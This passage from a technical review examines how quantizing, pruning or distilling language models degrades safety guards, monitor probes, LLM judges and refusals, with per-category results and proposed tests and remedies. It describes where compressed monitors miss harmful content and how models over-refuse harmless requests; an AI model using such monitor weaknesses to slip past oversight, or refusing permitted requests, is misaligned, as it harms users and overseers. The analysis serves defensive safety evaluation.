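| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

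In English, the compressed guard scored 0.5 points higher than the 16-bit guard. Meta trained the two separately, so one isn't a compressed copy of the other, and apparently only the compressed guard learned from the larger teacher. Learning from the teacher added more than twice that 0.5-point lead, so compression by itself may well have reduced accuracy somewhat.

In Fedorov and colleagues' results, the compressed guard's F1 is equal or higher in four of the eight other languages, and its false-positive rate is lower in none. On average over those languages, false positives rose from 8.1 to 10.9 per cent. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the compressed guard has better F1 and false-positive rates in five of the eight.

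In German, F1 hardly moved although false positives more than doubled, so the compressed guard must also have caught more of the harmful text. It was flagging more of everything. The paper doesn't say how much of the test set was harmful, so we can't tell whether the guard also became worse at separating harmful text from harmless text. By d′, which measures that separation, it went from about 2.3 to 2.1 if half the test set was harmful, but improved from about 2.6 to 2.9 if 30 per cent was. French looks like a plain loss, since F1 fell while false positives rose sixfold. However, the 16-bit guard's false positive rate of 1.2 per cent in French is oddly low, since even the guard with 8 billion weights had a rate of 3.6 per cent.

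The results aren't broken down by category of harm, even though the guard names categories in its output, so a single F1 score could hide a large drop in one category. If self-harm made up 1 per cent of the harmful items and the guard's recall on it fell from 90 to 45 per cent, overall recall would fall by less than half a percentage point. Fedorov and colleagues do warn that defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date facts, and they recommend the larger guard where an operator has the resources to run it.

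### Students of a larger guard

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) report results by category in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3-8B to label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels. They then tested Llama Guard and the smaller models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts whose labels came from other sources.

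The teacher caught 73.6 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless ones. A student with half a billion weights, based on Qwen2.5, caught 70.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent. Their d′ values were almost the same, 2.29 for the teacher and 2.32 for the student, so the student separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well but had a slightly higher threshold for flagging. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million weights, caught 77.1 per cent but wrongly flagged 10.3 per cent, and its d′ was lower, at 2.00.

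The results by category, from a smaller and more balanced part of the test, are less even. The scores are F1.

| Category | Harmful items | Teacher | Qwen2.5 student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
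| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The Qwen2.5 student lost the most on self-harm, the rarest harmful category in the training data, with about 1,300 examples. This doesn't show that distillation generally hurts performance on rare categories, because DistilBERT, with about an eighth of the weights, lost only about a point on self-harm and did worse on harmful advice.

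In one student model that Cruz Filho and colleagues retrained, the way training handled rare categories mattered more than model size. Their normal recipe gives extra weight to examples of rare categories. Without that weighting, the student's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and its average F1 over all categories fell from 0.422 to 0.251. Its false positive rate also fell, from 16.7 to 9.0 per cent, but only because it flagged less of everything. The share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7 to 26.0 per cent. This was a single training run, but the effect is large.

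The teacher ran at 4 bits while labelling the prompts so that it would fit on a small graphics processor. Any effect of rounding on its labels is therefore in the students' training data, and there were no labels from a 16-bit version to compare them with.

### Guards that were small from the start

A small guard model is not necessarily a compressed one. Na trained LeanGuard, which has 395 million weights, directly on labelled conversations rather than compressing a larger version, and it matched guards several times its size that write out their reasoning. In the benchmark tables of *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion weights, has an average F1 of 82.4 on English requests. The 8-billion-weight version scores 83.9 in the same mode, and the older Llama Guard 3-8B scores 76.2.

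Judging text as safe or unsafe doesn't seem to need a very large model. But we can't infer from this how rounding or pruning the weights of a working guard model would affect it, because a network can be big enough for a task and still lose the solution it has learned.

Students trained only on a teacher's labels are hard to distinguish from ordinary small guards, since they differ mainly in who wrote the labels. In another experiment, Na randomly corrupted 30 per cent of LeanGuard's training labels, and the model's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. A student can evidently tolerate many random mistakes by its teacher.

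Distilled models may also inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that students pick up their teachers' wrong answers disproportionately, and more so the more heavily training relies on the teacher. That work didn't test guards, but the teacher used by Cruz Filho and colleagues had systematic blind spots. For example, it often failed to flag personal information, and they had to override its labels with hand-written rules.

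### Quantizing all or part of a guard

Wang and Li did quantize a guard after training it. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights to detect harmful content and attempts at manipulation, then applied GPTQ, and they report that it kept over 98 per cent of its benchmark accuracy. (They describe the result as having 3.3 billion parameters. GPTQ doesn't remove any weights, so this is probably a measure of storage. At 4 bits each, 14 billion weights take up about as much space as 3.5 billion at 16 bits.)

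A guard whose accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 88.2 would keep 98 per cent of its accuracy but make 18 per cent more mistakes. Wang and Li, who make the quantized guard, compare it in their benchmark tables with other developers' guards but not with its own 16-bit version.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, froze five guards from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families and compressed only the small LoRA-style adaptors they trained to fit each guard to new safety labels. They wanted to prove an upper limit on a guard's error rate. This limit gets tighter when what the guard has learned can be described in fewer bits. The smallest adaptor for the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard consists of 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total.

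On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled conversations, Lamb and colleagues' compact adaptors had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA adaptors. Most of the extra error was present before quantization and came from giving the adaptors so few trainable parameters. Rounding also did some harm, since on the two larger datasets the 4-bit adaptors had better guarantees than the 2-bit ones. The billions of weights in the guards themselves never changed, so these experiments don't test a quantized guard in the usual sense.

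The best comparison of the same finished guard with and without quantization comes from *SAFEVISION*, in which Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built an image guard with 8 billion weights and stored its key-value cache at 4 bits. In the table, accuracy is the share of images the guard put in the right category.

| Test set | Images | Original | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (ten categories) | 2,454 | 92.0% | 91.3% |
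| VisionHarm-C (fifteen categories) | 2,863 | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Sexual images | 22,400 | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Violence | 11,073 | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Gunmen | 1,310 | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Self-hanging | 544 | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| Cigarettes | 395 | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| Weapons | 89 | 98.9% | 100.0% |

The guard became 2.6 per cent faster. The loss is negligible on the mixed sets but not on several of the single-subject sets. Errors on the cigarette pictures quadrupled, from about 12 to 48. The gain on weapons is one image.

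The mixed sets could easily miss such losses. In VisionHarm-T, 82 per cent of the test images are either safe or in the category of weapons and substance abuse, and only 15 images show self-harm. But the type of harm may not be the cause. Cigarettes belong to the weapons and substance abuse category, which makes up 47 per cent of VisionHarm-T, where accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The cause seems more likely to be something about the particular pictures, such as smaller margins.

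The quantized guard may still have flagged some of the images it failed to categorize correctly as unsafe, but under the wrong category. Before quantization, the guard flagged 88.2 per cent of the self-hanging images as unsafe and put 82.2 per cent in the right category. For the quantized version, Xu, Pan and colleagues report only the percentage put in the right category.

### How much recall varies between harms

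In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) report results by harm category, which most of these studies do not. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of safe requests, then measured the share of harmful requests it caught in each of 14 categories. The table shows seven of these categories, and its last column gives the highest score of any other model in each.

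| Harmful requests | Items | Iris Content Guard | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and coercive control | 120 | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| Fraud | 88 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Biological weapons | 130 | 81.5% | 62.3% |
| Cyber offence | 93 | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Self-harm | 93 | 75.3% | 68.8% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 90 | 73.3% | 58.9% |
| Chemical weapons | 157 | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| All 14 categories | 1,479 | 78.6% | 66.1% |

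The guard misses nearly two in five chemical-weapons requests, whereas an operator who knew only the overall figure would expect it to miss about one in five. It does much better on replies, catching 91.7 per cent of harmful replies about chemical weapons.

Iris Content Guard is a pruned model with low recall on chemical weapons, but that isn't evidence that pruning damaged it, because the other models in the comparison also do poorly on that category. The comparison doesn't include Iris's unpruned parent or the larger teacher model that supplied some of its training labels.

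To prune the guard model, Ovalle and colleagues first trained probes on every layer of its 32-layer parent. They found that harm was easier to detect at layer 18 than at the end, so they discarded the last 14 layers. Those layers may have served mainly to produce fluent text, which a guard doesn't need to do. They also halved the number of experts (blocks of weights that the model uses for only some tokens), keeping the ones that the parent used most on a sample of the training data.

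### Risks of a compressed monitor

The most immediate risk is that a threshold chosen for the original guard no longer fits the compressed one. Wang and Li's guard compares the scores of two possible first tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and flags a request if the resulting probability of "unsafe" passes a threshold, such as 0.5. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to a margin of 0.41 between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores. If compression lowered every margin by 0.5, that request's probability would drop to 0.48 and the guard would let it through. The guard would still rank requests in the same order, so a new threshold of 0.38 would restore its old decisions. Kaya found a shift much like this in a quantized chat model's refusals. The extra false positives in Meta's results suggest a similar shift in guards, but they come from a guard that Meta had retrained.

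Misses may also concentrate in rare categories. Meta kept the neurons with the highest average activity, and Ovalle and colleagues kept the most used experts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in a thousand, always in text about nerve agents, and zero otherwise. Its mean squared activation is 0.1. A neuron with a constant activation of 0.5 scores 0.25, so Meta's rule would remove the nerve-agent neuron first. Later training might repair the loss if it included enough examples of such text. Cruz Filho and colleagues' retrained student shows that distillation can fail in this way, but this failure has not been demonstrated in pruned or quantized guards.

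Nobody in these studies tested whether a guard and a chat model from the same family fail on the same inputs. This matters because an operator relies on the guard to catch what the chat model lets through. If a compressed chat model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and its guard misses 10 per cent, 1 per cent get past both when the failures are independent. If the guard misses half of the requests that the chat model answers, 5 per cent get past both. Shared training data or a shared quantizer could cause this overlap. Fedorov and colleagues note that a guard needn't share its architecture or weights with the model it protects.

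A compressed model used as a judge could miss the damage it is supposed to measure. Kaya's 4-bit judge undercounted harmful replies, but there was no 16-bit judge for comparison, so it is unclear whether compression was the cause. It plausibly could be, since rounding made one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models easier to fool, but no known audit has gone wrong for this reason. Checking the judge against human labels, as Kharinaev and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution, though good overall agreement doesn't rule out more frequent errors on replies from the compressed model being tested.

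### The missing test

None of these studies quantizes all the weights of a finished text guard and reports recall for each kind of harm before and after. Such a test would need no new training. It could start by comparing a 16-bit guard with five quantized versions of it, for example an 8-bit version, a 3-bit version and versions made with Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ, all running in the same software.

Detecting a fall in recall from 95 to 90 per cent would require roughly 220 harmful items per category, or about 3,100 across 14 categories. Ovalle and colleagues have between 87 and 157 harmful requests per category. Adding 10,000 harmless items would produce about 100 false flags at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The results should give recall at the original threshold and after resetting the threshold for each build.

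Some newer guards, such as Shieldstral, follow a policy that the operator writes in the prompt. As a matched control, the same guard could be given a policy unrelated to safety, such as flagging questions about tax but not about accounting, with test items chosen so that the uncompressed guard has the same margins under both policies. If quantization hurt performance more under the safety policy, that would be direct evidence of selective loss in a guard. Running the same requests through compressed chat models from the guard's own family and from another would show whether the guard and the chat models fail on the same requests.

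This experiment would be quick to run. Cruz Filho and colleagues' 8-billion-weight teacher labelled 3.4 prompts per second on a small graphics processor. At that speed, the six versions of the guard could label 13,000 items each in under seven hours in total.

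## Whether to exempt safety components from compression

An operator can avoid testing how quantization affects a guard model by leaving the guard at 16 bits, since its existing test results will still apply. A monitor probe is harder to exempt, because its input comes from the compressed chat model. Refusal is harder still, because it depends on the same weights as everything else the chat model does.

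### What each exemption costs

A weight takes up 2 bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A chat model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 35 GB at 4 bits. A guard with a billion weights adds 0.5 GB at 4 bits or 2 GB at 16 bits, so exempting it raises the total by about 4 per cent. On a phone, the same guard might run beside a chat model with 3 billion weights, which needs only 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so the exempt guard would be larger than the chat model.

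| What stays at 16 bits | Everything at 4 bits | With the exemption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B guard beside a 70B chat model | 35.5 GB | 37 GB | 4% |
| 8B guard beside a 70B chat model | 39 GB | 51 GB | 31% |
| 1B guard beside a 3B chat model | 2 GB | 3.5 GB | 75% |
| 5% of a 70B chat model's weights | 35 GB | 40 GB | 15% |
| 60% of a 70B chat model's weights | 35 GB | 98 GB | 180% |
| The lower half of a 70B chat model's layers | 35 GB | 87.5 GB | 150% |

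These figures leave out scales and the key-value cache.

A probe with 4,096 numbers takes up only 8 kilobytes at 16 bits, but preserving its input takes much more memory. To give a probe halfway up the model the same activations as before compression, an operator would have to keep every layer below it at 16 bits, as in the last row. Refitting the probe to the compressed model would take much less memory.

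Exempting refusal from compression means finding the weights it depends on and keeping them at 16 bits while compressing the rest to 4. If 5 per cent of the weights were enough, the average would rise from 4 to 4.6 bits per weight. Storing their positions would add at least another 0.29 bits per weight if they were scattered through the model. If refusal depends on more than a third of the weights, this approach takes more memory than storing the whole model at 8 bits.

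### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, followed their audit of quantized models with two remedies. The simpler one scores every weight for its importance to safety, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The score for a weight W is

$$\left|\,W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right| ,$$

where L is the loss on a set of example replies. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, however large the weight is, so the score may favour large weights too much.

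Chen and colleagues compared this method with ordinary 4-bit AWQ under six sampling settings. AWQ raised Llama 2 7B's attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points, while the version with protected weights stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's rate. On Gemma 7B, AWQ raised the rate by 5.7 to 7.5 points, and the protected version raised it by at most 0.8.

The method worked in this test, but it may have used a lot of memory. The paper selects 60 per cent of the weights by default. If this test used that default, the "4-bit" model averaged 11.2 bits per weight. The paper also doesn't compare the selected weights with an equal share chosen at random, so the benefit could come from the extra precision alone.

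The AWQ results are puzzling too, because attack success on Llama 2 rose almost as much at 8 bits as at 4, even though the rounding step is about a sixteenth as large at 8 bits. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit build. Something other than rounding, such as a difference in software, may have caused part of the rise.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto score each weight by its average squared gradient on harmful requests minus its average squared gradient on ordinary instructions. They add a similar score for social bias, then keep the top 60 per cent of weights at 16 bits. The squared gradient suits rounding better than Chen and colleagues' score because it doesn't depend on the size of the weight. But the subtraction can leave out weights that matter for both safety and general ability. A weight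 that scores 10 for safety and 9 for general ability gets a total of 1, so it ranks below a weight that scores 2 and 0.

The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with 60% of weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 28.3% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

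The results in the last column, which Al Hakim and colleagues present as a success, can't come from preserving the original's behaviour, because perfect preservation would give 15.2 per cent in Korean, not 66.1. The remaining rounding errors may have pushed the model strongly towards refusal, or something else in the setup may have changed. The 8-bit build stayed much closer to the original and needs about 8 GB, compared with 11 GB for the protected build.

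The share of protected weights made little difference on a set of English requests that models should decline. The original model gave harmful replies to 6.1 per cent of the requests, and the model compressed with ordinary AWQ did so for 6.0 per cent. When 60, 40 or 20 per cent of the weights were protected, the rates were 4.3, 5.1 and 4.8 per cent respectively. Because ordinary AWQ did no damage on this test, the results can't show whether protecting 20 per cent of the weights is enough to prevent damage.

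### Why extra precision can be wasted

Some mixed-precision methods give protected weights more bits and take those bits from other weights, so the model stays the same size. In a model that averages 3 bits per weight, raising a quarter of the weights to 4 bits means cutting another quarter to 2. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error to about a quarter, so if the error at 3 bits is 1, it falls to 0.25 in the protected group and rises to 4 in the other. The exchange is worthwhile only if each unit of error does more than four times as much damage in the protected group as in the other.

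*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) reports that uneven precision helped one model and hurt another, in tests that measured perplexity rather than safety. On Mistral-7B at 3 bits, it recovered between 77 and 90 per cent of the perplexity that uniform quantization had lost. On the much smaller GPT-2 at exactly 3 bits, it did worse, with more than twice the perplexity of uniform quantization (86.36 against 38.35).

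Finding the weights to exempt is also harder at low precision. Importance scores usually come from the original model, but *ScaleBITS* (2026) reports that these scores couldn't usefully rank layers once most of the weights had been heavily quantized. Scores calculated on the quantized model worked better. A weight that seems unimportant for refusal in the original model may become important after quantization changes the weights around it.

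The direct evidence on partial protection is mixed. Kaya found that a build of Qwen2.5-3B with some weights at 6 bits shifted by 8.0 points, more than the 6.2 points for the uniform 4-bit build. Chang and colleagues recovered only about a fifth of the lost perplexity when they restored a model's last seven layers to 16 bits. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes keeping neurons linked to safety at higher precision. Rath and Maliakkal suggest, but did not test, doing the same for weights that help a model answer "unknown" instead of guessing from a stereotype.

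### Training refusals back into a quantized model

Chen and colleagues' main remedy, the Q-resafe patch, leaves every weight at low precision and retrains some of them:

1. Send each prompt to the original model and the quantized one. Record the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected.
2. Score the weights and select the top 60 per cent.
3. Train the quantized model with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Change only the selected weights, and round the changes to the model's low-precision format.
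4. Recalculate the selection every 1,000 steps.

This needs no human labels, because the original model supplies the preferred replies. The next table shows how changing different shares of the weights affects a 4-bit Llama 2 7B. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Share of weights trained | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
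| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The patch removed most of the harm in about an hour, but the results don't support the idea that refusal depends on a small set of weights. Training a fifth of the weights left attack success at 13.9 per cent, and training all of them gave the best results on both measures. Selecting weights mainly saved time. On another 4-bit build, ordinary preference training matched the patch's attack success of 2.4 per cent but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2.

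The original 16-bit model scored 6.65 on MT-Bench. The versions with at least 40 per cent of their weights trained all scored higher, so their training did more than restore what quantization had removed. It is also unclear how much of the damage came from quantization. Chen and colleagues tested four quantizers, three of which also train the model on sample conversations, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal even at 16 bits. They give no result for a 16-bit model trained on the same harmless conversations, so the effects of quantization and fine-tuning can't be separated.

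### Adding safety to the quantizer's objective

Other methods act during quantization. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that a quantizer which only reproduces the model's outputs has no reason to give priority to what safety training changed. Their loss compares the quantized model with both the chat model and the base model from which developers trained it:

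$$L=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantized}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantized}}).$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

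Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. The chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2. If the quantized model gives it 0.7, the loss is −0.28. At 0.9 the loss is −1.02, and at 0.99 it is −2.24. The loss keeps falling after the quantized model matches the chat model, so minimizing it pushes the quantized model to exaggerate whatever training changed. According to the paper's appendix, a simpler version, with α at 1 and no limit on the number of tokens, is lowest when the quantized and chat models match, but the same example contradicts this. In the experiments, this version raised perplexity to about 69,000. Limiting the second term to 500 tokens kept the method stable.

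Wee and colleagues tested models with 4-bit weights and activations. On SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, their method scored higher than the best existing quantizer on three models, though not by much:

| Model | Original | Best existing quantizer | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

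The method adds little time to quantization, taking 26 minutes instead of 22 for Llama 2 7B. It needs no harmful prompts, and the resulting model runs no more slowly. It does require the base model, which not every developer releases. A bigger weakness is the test, because Kharinaev and colleagues found that SafetyBench scores stayed the same even after a model's refusal direction was removed. Wee and colleagues report attack success only for Qwen2-7B, where their method did best. The gain on Llama 3.1 may also be slightly inflated, because they compared several values of α on the same benchmark and 0.75 scored highest.

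*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair a different kind of damage. A company can accidentally weaken a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on its own data. The method first trains a probe on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It then quantizes the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing scales and clipping limits that aim to keep each layer's output the same for harmless requests and move the activations for harmful requests further to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. This move should make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

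In one test, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 44.2 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on data in which 10 per cent of the examples were harmful. Q-realign reduced this to 8.7 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best competing defence. Accuracy on academic questions fell only from 48.3 to 47.8 per cent. Q-realign took about 40 minutes and could run on a consumer graphics card.

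These experiments show that the choice of scales can change refusal a great deal even at 8 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't guarantee that a build behaves like the original. They don't show that Q-realign protects refusal from rounding, because fine-tuning caused the damage. An operator should avoid using the same probes as monitors afterwards, because the quantizer has adjusted the activations to suit those probes and their scores are no longer independent evidence.

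### Harmful requests in the calibration sample

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests to the sample text that a quantizer or pruning method uses. Chhabra and Khalili found that fewer attacks succeeded when the sample text for pruning was harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary instructions. This takes almost no extra work, but the sample needs the right replies and the right balance.

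Chen and colleagues compressed Llama 2 with AQLM, a quantizer that also fine-tunes the model. The attack success rate was 18.5 per cent when the calibration set held harmless conversations, and 77.4 per cent when it held ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Anyone who downloads a calibration set should check what it contains, because a method that fine-tunes on the set will train the model to give similar replies.

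Tan and colleagues tested different balances of harmful and harmless requests in their sample, which usually had 150 harmful and 50 harmless ones. When they used only harmful requests, the model gave very few harmful replies, but only because its output had become incoherent.

### Whether protected models refuse harmless requests

A method can reduce attack success through a threshold shift alone, so a fair test also needs harmless requests that sound harmful.

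| Method | Tests of harm | Tests of usefulness | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AdvBench | Conversation and instructions | No |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three sets of harmful requests, SafetyBench | Instructions | None among the safety tests |
| Wee and colleagues | SafetyBench, AdvBench for one model | Perplexity and 11 general tests | No |
| Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task or academic questions | No |
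| Chhabra and Khalili | Plain and disguised harmful requests | Five general tests | No |

The usefulness tests would detect a model that refused nearly everything, but they contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Q-realign could plausibly make a model refuse more of these. Its probes were trained on ordinary instructions and harmful requests, so they might classify a harmless question with alarming words as harmful. The large gains in Korean and Arabic also need to be checked for refusals of harmless questions.

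Xu and colleagues did include XSTest's harmless requests when they tested quantized caches. Anyone testing the methods in the table could do the same, since there are only 250 of them.

### Exempting a guard or testing it

The best reason to exempt a guard is that tests can miss rare failures. If quantization made a guard miss one extra harmful request in every 1,000, a test with 300 harmful requests would show no extra misses about three times in four. An operator who keeps the guard at 16 bits doesn't need to look for misses caused by quantization. In a data centre this uses a few per cent more memory, which seems reasonable when so little is known about quantized guards.

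The case for exempting a guard model is weaker on a phone. The 2 GB needed for a 16-bit guard with 1 billion weights could instead hold a 4-bit guard with 4 billion. The larger guard may hold more knowledge about subjects that require up-to-date facts, but the small differences between Qwen3Guard models of different sizes suggest that size doesn't always help much. The larger guard also needs more computation for every message. The better choice depends on how much the larger guard loses at 4 bits, which only a test can show.

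A guard model that is left uncompressed still needs some testing if it checks the chat model's replies. Its developer will have tested it on replies from other models, and a compressed chat model may produce more repetitive or half-finished text. The guard could also miss the same harmful requests that the chat model answers. Retesting the whole system would reveal both problems, which exempting the guard would not. Developers can do both, because a retest takes hours and the exemption often takes little memory.

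For refusal, testing looks better than exemption at present. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit build with its original. An operator who lacks the memory for 8 bits could make several 4-bit builds with different quantizers and keep the one that behaves most like the original on harmful and harmless requests. This takes no extra memory once the model is running. The chosen build may have done best partly by chance, so the operator should check it on new prompts.

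### Training and testing at the final precision

A developer can avoid much of the problem by training the model at the precision at which users will run it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Safety training then happens with the rounding errors already present, and the published tests apply to the released weights.

Low-precision training isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues compared three methods at 4 bits, training with each on harmless sample conversations. Attacks on the original Llama 2 succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time.

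| Method | When training takes place | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | After quantization | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | During quantization, all weights | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | During quantization, small add-on | 42.3% |

Al Hakim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training during quantization is worse for safety than quantizing afterwards. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that training during quantization is generally better if the sample is harmless. The table doesn't clearly support either view, since one of the two methods that train during quantization did slightly better than AQLM and the other did much worse. Both methods' training aimed at usefulness. Chen and colleagues suggest building safety into low-precision training as future work.

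After a developer releases a model at 4 bits, users may still convert it to 2 bits or quantize its key-value cache, and the developer's tests would not cover either change.

### Developers' practice and the EU's Code of Practice

Developers differ in how they document compressed versions of their models. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes a model that was 4-bit from the start, Meta published error rates for its compressed guard, and Qwen's guide to making compressed copies describes only a perplexity check. A user therefore can't assume that a safety result published under a model's name applies to every file with that name.

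The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks from their models and, in general, to have independent evaluators test them.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company can skip the independent evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The comparison relies partly on benchmark performance. This exception could matter for compressed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exception to the duty to publish summaries of safety work.

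If a company used this exception for a 4-bit version of its own model, it would need to choose benchmarks carefully, because scores on general benchmarks often barely change after quantization, even when the model refuses noticeably more or fewer requests. A convincing comparison would test both harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, using the software and cache settings that users will run. It would also set the largest acceptable difference in advance.

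The code also applies only to companies that sign it, but volunteers make many of the 4-bit copies that people download. A developer could close much of this gap by testing a few popular formats and publishing the results with the weights, or by releasing its own tested 4-bit version.
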